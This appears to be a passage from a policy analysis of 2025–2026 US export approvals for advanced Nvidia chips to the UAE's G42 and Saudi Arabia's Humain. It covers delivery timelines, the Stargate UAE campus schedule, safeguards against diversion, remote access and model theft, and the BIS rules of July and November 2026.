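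Some evidence does support the larger reading. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025) reports that the approval gave G42 the chips it needed for the campus's 200-megawatt first phase. *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, a page in the research group Epoch AI's data center directory, projects that this phase will hold the equivalent of 253,000 H100s. That is about 100,000 GB300 GPUs, since each does roughly 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100. An allowance of 35,000 single GPUs would fill about a third of the first phase, and 35,000 modules would fill about 70 percent. Oracle's licenses might make up the difference, because Oracle will help operate the cluster. Single GPUs are still the more natural reading of the department's statement.

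On that reading, the approval covered 35 percent of the 100,000 chips a year that G42 would get under the reported quota. The department did not say what period the 35,000 chips covered or when a next installment would come. Talal Al Kaissi, the G42 executive who handled much of the negotiation with the department, told Semafor that the campus was "going to require a lot more".

The gap was even wider for Humain. The company had advertised 600,000 chips over three years, according to Just Security, and the approval covered about 6 percent of them. The Decoder reported that the first phase of Humain's May 2025 deal with Nvidia was for 18,000 GB300s, so the company could complete that order with nearly half its allowance left.

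### The first deliveries

Humain received chips first. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, announced the arrival of its first shipment on LinkedIn on December 29, 2025, 40 days after the approval, according to Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* (2025). Just Security later wrote that some Saudi government services were reportedly using the new hardware.

On May 8, 2026, 170 days after the November approval, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said that a first batch of advanced chips had reached the UAE and that others would follow (Al Otaiba, 2026, *Ambassador Al Otaiba Delivers Remarks at SCSP AI+ Expo*). He didn't say how many chips had arrived or who received them, but he had just mentioned the approval and the campus. Just Security took the batch to be G42's. The South China Morning Post (2026) identified the chips as Blackwell Ultra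 GPUs, the type in the GB300.

Microsoft had been running Nvidia chips in the UAE since the Biden administration, though The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026) may give the impression that the country had none before. Microsoft's 21,500 A100 equivalents are the only published figure for chips that any of the four companies already had there. The number of GB300s it has since installed is not public. Its blog post gave the amount the new licenses allowed, and Semafor reported in November 2025 that the company was shipping chips but did not say how many had arrived.

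There is no official explanation for the 170-day wait. Just Security blames infighting in the Trump administration for stalled exports, and the war with Iran for construction delays and supply chain problems. The war can explain only part of the wait, since the attacks on Gulf data centers began in March 2026, more than three months after the approval. Humain's quicker delivery suggests that the UAE's own terms or plans caused the delay, rather than a shortage at Nvidia. G42 may also have had little reason to hurry, because the buildings for the chips were unfinished.

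In a January 2026 memo, the Middle East Institute asked the US government to define the time between approval and delivery. Advanced chips lose much of their value when the next generation comes out, so a buyer that waits half a year for delivery has paid for performance it could not use.

No later announcement gives a chip count for G42. Just Security found that only the first batch, of undisclosed size, had reached the company before July 2026, when BIS lifted the requirement for individual licenses. The UAE Embassy's web page *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* postdates that change but still cites the May delivery and promises more shipments.

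The larger figures from later in 2026 are poor evidence of deliveries. CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI*, published in August, is about a different Emirati company, Aleria, whose expansion includes a data center in the United States, so some of the 16,000 chips may never go to the UAE. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports planned capacity, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer. At Just Security's ratio, 84 megawatts would hold about 29,000 GB300s, slightly fewer than BIS had approved for Humain the previous November.

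### The first 200 megawatts

G42 can't run its chips at the campus until the buildings are finished and have power. On the day of the November approval, Al Otaiba (2025) described the campus as on schedule in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*. Two weeks later, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who heads the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, said he expected the first 200 megawatts to be ready in the third quarter of 2026 (The National, 2025). More than 5,000 workers were then on the site (The National, 2025).

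The project seems to have missed that date. In May 2026 Al Otaiba said the first 200 megawatts would come online "very soon", and in June the target was the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). The third quarter ended without an announced opening. On October 26, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported that G42 still expected the first 200 megawatts in 2026 but had not given a date.

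A delay of a few months would be normal even in peacetime. Before the war, the UAE took about 22 months on average to connect a 100-megawatt data center, according to a model that Just Security cites. Epoch AI dates the start of land clearing to June 9, 2025, and 22 months from then would be April 2027. There is also a plan to spread the rest of the campus over several protected sites, and Reuters could not establish how the changes would affect the schedule (Stan, 2026, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*).

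On November 18, 2026, Epoch AI listed Stargate UAE as under construction, with no computing power in operation, and projected 200 megawatts for December 1. It based that date partly on a similar data center in the emirate of Ajman that was running more than a year late. Its newest satellite image of the Abu Dhabi site was a year old and showed two partly built halls, so neither the figure for computing power in operation nor the December date was based on a recent view of the buildings.

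## The security conditions and the 2026 rule that replaced many of the licenses

None of the license texts appears to be public, as expected under the confidentiality rules in the Export Control Reform Act. Outsiders know the conditions only from short descriptions by the Commerce Department and the companies.

When the U.S. Department of Commerce approved chips for G42 and Humain in November 2025, it required both companies to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". BIS was still "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", so the department apparently announced the approvals before the terms were complete. Microsoft wrote that its September licenses were based on "updated and stringent technology safeguards" and that its Biden-era licenses had also carried cybersecurity and national security conditions, but it did not list the safeguards or the conditions.

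The most specific official description came a year later, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). (SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI.) The announcement likens Qatar's security requirements to those in earlier deals in the region. It mentions physical access, remote access and Know Your Customer (KYC) checks, in which a seller verifies who its customers are, but does not explain how strict any of these requirements are.

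BIS published conditions for chip exports to China in a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register. The rule requires the recipient to screen customers and prevent unauthorized remote access. It also caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States. There seems to be no comparable public list of conditions for the UAE.

### The safeguards Microsoft and G42 describe

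The conditions have to address the risk of model theft as well as diversion and remote access. Someone who copies the weights of an advanced model from a server in Abu Dhabi gets the model without moving any chips.

The oldest safeguard is the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which Microsoft and G42 signed in April 2024 alongside Microsoft's investment. Despite its name, it is a contract between the two companies, which consulted both governments and members of Congress while drafting it. According to Microsoft, it binds both companies to meet or exceed US standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection and know-your-customer checks, commitments that on paper cover all three risks.

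Microsoft is well placed to check G42's compliance, since it is a party to the contract and its president sits on G42's board, but it would be checking a company in which it has invested $1.5 billion. Congress has had less access to G42. The UAE's ambassador "personally intervened" to stop staff of the House Select Committee on China from meeting G42 about the Microsoft deal, according to a committee spokesperson quoted in WebJosh's *UAE blocks meetings between AI firm G42 and U.S. congressional staffers*.

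G42 calls its own system the Regulated Technology Environment. The safeguards it describes include separate networks, screening of customers and staff, and monitoring of how customers use the computing power. They address different risks:

| Safeguard | Diversion | Remote access by Chinese users | Theft of models | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42 agreement | Yes | Yes | Yes | The two companies |
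| Separate networks | No | Partly | Yes | G42, or an inspector with access to the systems |
| Customer screening | No | Yes | Partly | G42, or an inspector who sees customer records |
| Staff screening | Partly | Partly | Yes | G42 |
| Monitoring of computing use | Partly | Yes | Partly | G42, or an inspector who sees usage records |

A Chinese AI company could rent chips through a newly formed firm in a third country. Screening would fail to catch this if G42 checked only the firm that signed the contract. G42 might still notice through monitoring that a small new customer was training a very large model, but it would then have to investigate and cut off a paying client. An outsider would have trouble telling whether it had.

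Diversion is easier to check than remote use. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, according to the Federal Register notice of July 2026. An inspector can count racks and compare them with shipping records, but that does not reveal who is using them over a network. BIS may also lack the staff for this work. The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department's National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026) reports that the agency's chief described enforcement as understaffed.

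In its November 2025 press release, carried by AAP as *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, G42 described the environment as "approved under" Commerce Department and BIS guidelines. The department's own statement that month did not mention the environment.

### American operators and G42

Lutnick required that an "approved American data center operator" run the chips sold to allies. Enforcement is easier with an American operator because US courts can reach its executives and records, and a serious violation in Abu Dhabi would endanger its business at home. The main penalty for G42 would be the loss of American chips. That is a heavy penalty, but Washington would have to impose it on a company chaired by a partner government's national security adviser.

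The operator's nationality matters less for remote access. Even an American cloud company can rent a Chinese customer access to chips in Abu Dhabi unless a regulation or license condition forbids it, so Lutnick's test could not replace know-your-customer (KYC) requirements.

It is unclear whether the November 2025 approval met the test. G42 was the buyer, but OpenAI and Oracle are to operate Stargate UAE, so chips that G42 bought for that cluster could still have an American operator, unlike chips that G42 ran for its own cloud customers. The department's public statement did not limit G42 to buying chips for Stargate UAE.

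The department still distinguished between operators in the Qatar deal a year later. Through 2028, it will authorize up to 100,000 chips for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 for data centers that US companies operate in Qatar. QAI's share is a third, whereas press reports in May 2025 put G42's at a fifth.

### What the July 2026 rule changed

On July 10, 2026, BIS moved the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, which includes NATO countries and other close allies. The UAE is the only A:5 country that belongs to none of the multilateral export control regimes, through which states coordinate their controls, according to *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report in Gulf Times.

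Moving the UAE to country group A:5 would have freed every buyer there from the chip license requirement, because BIS was not enforcing that requirement for A:5 countries. BIS therefore kept the requirement for the UAE specifically and exempted a list of recipients. *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE*, a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, stresses that the new country group "does not by itself free up AI chip exports".

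An exporter can ship without a license only if the ultimate consignee and every end user are on the list. Microsoft can bring GB300s into its own Abu Dhabi data center without a license, but it would need one to transfer any of them to an unlisted Emirati company.

The list has three parts:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned corporations or government contractors.
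- G42 and its subsidiary Core42.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

The government agencies and the American companies can also use the Strategic Trade Authorization exception, which covers many military and dual-use goods, such as thermal cameras for guarding a data center. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) counts it among the most significant exceptions in the EAR. G42 and Core42 can receive only the computing items without a license. MGX, which Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs, is not on the list, but BIS "intends to favorably review" license applications that involve it. The rule does not cover Saudi Arabia, so Humain still depends on licenses and their conditions.

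The rule sets no limit on quantity and reserves no share for American companies. As long as G42 stays on the list, BIS cannot use licenses to enforce the reported quota or the four-to-one split. According to The Jerusalem Post, BIS stated that the UAE had committed to match its chip purchases with investment in US AI infrastructure, but Lutnick can no longer withhold a listed company's license until that investment arrives.

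Other companies can ask BIS to add them. The Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. Unlike in ordinary license reviews, the Departments of Defense and Energy have no formal role in these decisions.

BIS gave mostly military and commercial reasons for the change. Its *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the US-Israeli campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. According to a Wall Street Journal story that The Jerusalem Post summarized, Emirati officials had approached the White House after the campaign started and pointed to India, which had gained better trade terms after it became a major defense partner. Reducing paperwork cannot have been much of a motive, since BIS expected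 the whole rule to eliminate about 50 applications a year and save $950.

### The April 2027 deadline and G42's ownership

The approvals for G42 and Core42 last 270 days. BIS explained in the Federal Register notice that if the two companies "fail to become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, they will have to apply to stay on the list. The regulation itself is slightly stricter because it ends both approvals automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. G42 would apparently need BIS to act even if it had become a U.S. company.

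Chips that arrive before the deadline would presumably stay in Abu Dhabi whatever happens afterwards, because the approval concerns their delivery. That gives G42 a reason to order early, although its unfinished buildings limit how many chips it can use.

According to the Journal's sources, Emirati officials indicated in July 2026 that G42 planned to become a US company with mostly American investors. In the latest news of the talks, from September 4, Eastmoney's *阿布扎比G42据悉考虑引入美国控股股东 以确保获得先进AI芯片* (2026), a Chinese financial news item, relays a report that G42 was in preliminary discussions about bringing in American companies as majority shareholders. Another option was to create a new entity in the United States, and G42 had made no final decision.

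BIS did not define "U.S. companies" in the notice. Just Security expects American ownership to give the US government greater oversight of G42's operations. But investors can own most of a company's shares without controlling its board, and a US holding company could leave the same managers running the same data centers. If BIS looked only at where G42 was incorporated, the change would do little about diversion or remote access. Lutnick's original test concerned who ran the data center, which is more closely related to those risks.

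### Did the rule remove the limits on remote access?

Just Security argued in August 2026 that the limits on Chinese remote access had lapsed, because they existed only as conditions of licenses that no longer applied. It also warned that model weights might become harder to protect, since the US government would have less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf.

The text of the regulations largely supports the point about remote access. An approved recipient needs no license, so BIS has no license to attach conditions to. Under Part 750 of the EAR, the conditions of an earlier license also stop binding the exporter and the foreign recipient once the goods can be exported without a license. The requirement that every end user be on the list does not cover customers who rent chips over a network, because they do not receive the chips.

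The July rule removed BIS's advance check on diversion, but sending the chips on to China without a license remained illegal. BIS also noted that a place on the list "does not overcome" the license requirements in part 744 of the EAR, which cover certain end users and certain dangerous end uses, such as weapons programs. Those requirements are narrower than a ban on Chinese customers. The end-use requirements also apply only if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, about the forbidden use, which is difficult when the user is a customer's customer.

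The criticism may also be too sweeping, because some of the conditions may exist outside the licenses. The Microsoft–G42 agreement is a private contract, and the July rule did not cancel it. Four months after the rule, the Commerce Department's Qatar announcement attributed security requirements to the earlier "deals" and not to licenses, so some requirements may be in agreements that are still in force. But the announcement did not name the UAE, and Just Security saw no new Emirati security commitments in return for the rule.

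A second BIS rule closed much of the gap when it took effect on November 19, 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires a license for advanced chips if the exporter knows they are going to a data center that will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered, or with ultimate parents, in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

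Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives the threshold as 12 million points of total processing performance, the measure used in the export rules. A GB300 scores about 60,000, compared with about 5,000 for an A100, so the threshold is about 200 GB300s, or fewer than three racks. That is less than 1 percent of the chips that BIS approved for G42 in November 2025. A Chinese company that rented few enough chips to avoid triggering the requirement could not train a leading model on them.

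The new control applies worldwide. Because it is in part 744, a place on the UAE list should not exempt G42 or the American companies from it, based on BIS's July statement. It also applies when a data center takes on Chinese customers after the chips have arrived. Data centers that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what online shoppers see.

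For 132 days, listed companies in the UAE could receive chips without license conditions on remote access, and the new control did not yet exist. The damage at the main campus was probably small, since its first phase was apparently not yet operating. Other data centers in the country were running, but who rented their chips is not public.

The November rule does not restore every condition a license could impose. It requires data centers to investigate who owns their customers, but the UAE list has no published standard for guarding the buildings, screening staff or protecting models. It also does not require G42 to report to BIS. The November rule is stricter for US companies that want to import chips into Malaysia or Brazil without a license, because the exporter must file reports. The criticism of the July rule is strongest on the theft of models.

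### The replies and the questions from Congress

In the July notice, BIS defended its confidence in the UAE by calling the country "a regional leader" in strategic trade controls. It also cited its officer there and its work with Emirati authorities against illicit procurement. These arguments mainly concern smuggling and are weaker on remote access. BIS wrote a new control four months later, which suggests that the existing rules had not covered remote access well enough.

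Talal Al Kaissi, now Core42's chief executive, said the UAE's new status would strengthen AI security and disputed "inaccurate" commentary about it (Combs 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). G42 promised to keep "maintaining rigorous safeguards". BIS can let G42's approval lapse in April 2027, which gives the company a strong reason to keep that promise until then, but BIS would first have to find out about any failure.

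Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Journal that the UAE's help against Iran did not necessarily show that it could "keep a data center secure". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who served in the Trump and Biden administrations, warned in The Edge Singapore of "enormous national security risks". He also thought sales to the UAE could slow the construction of AI data centers in the United States.

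Career staff at the Commerce Department had objected too. Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access* cites three former officials and two other people who said the administration ignored the staff's warnings. In a letter from her office, Rep. Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, asked whether the Departments of State, Energy and Defense approved the change and whether the White House requested it. She also raised the World Liberty Financial investment, and the White House again denied any conflict of interest.

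On August 5, 2026, Senator Warren sent Lutnick seven questions in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). She asked for any analysis of the risk that entities linked to China's military or intelligence agencies could use G42's chips, and for any analysis of the UAE's history as a transit point for controlled technology. She also asked why the UAE had joined A:5 without belonging to any export control regime, and whether other countries would follow. Her letter cites a Journal report that intercepted communications showed China planning to use its relationship with G42 to steal American technology and AI algorithms.

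Warren overstated G42's license-free access when she wrote that it covered chips "and other sensitive U.S. technology", because G42's entry on the list covers only advanced computing items. Her question about access to G42's chips was justified, because in August no published rule specifically limited how much computing power G42 could rent to a Chinese company. No reply from Lutnick appears to be public.
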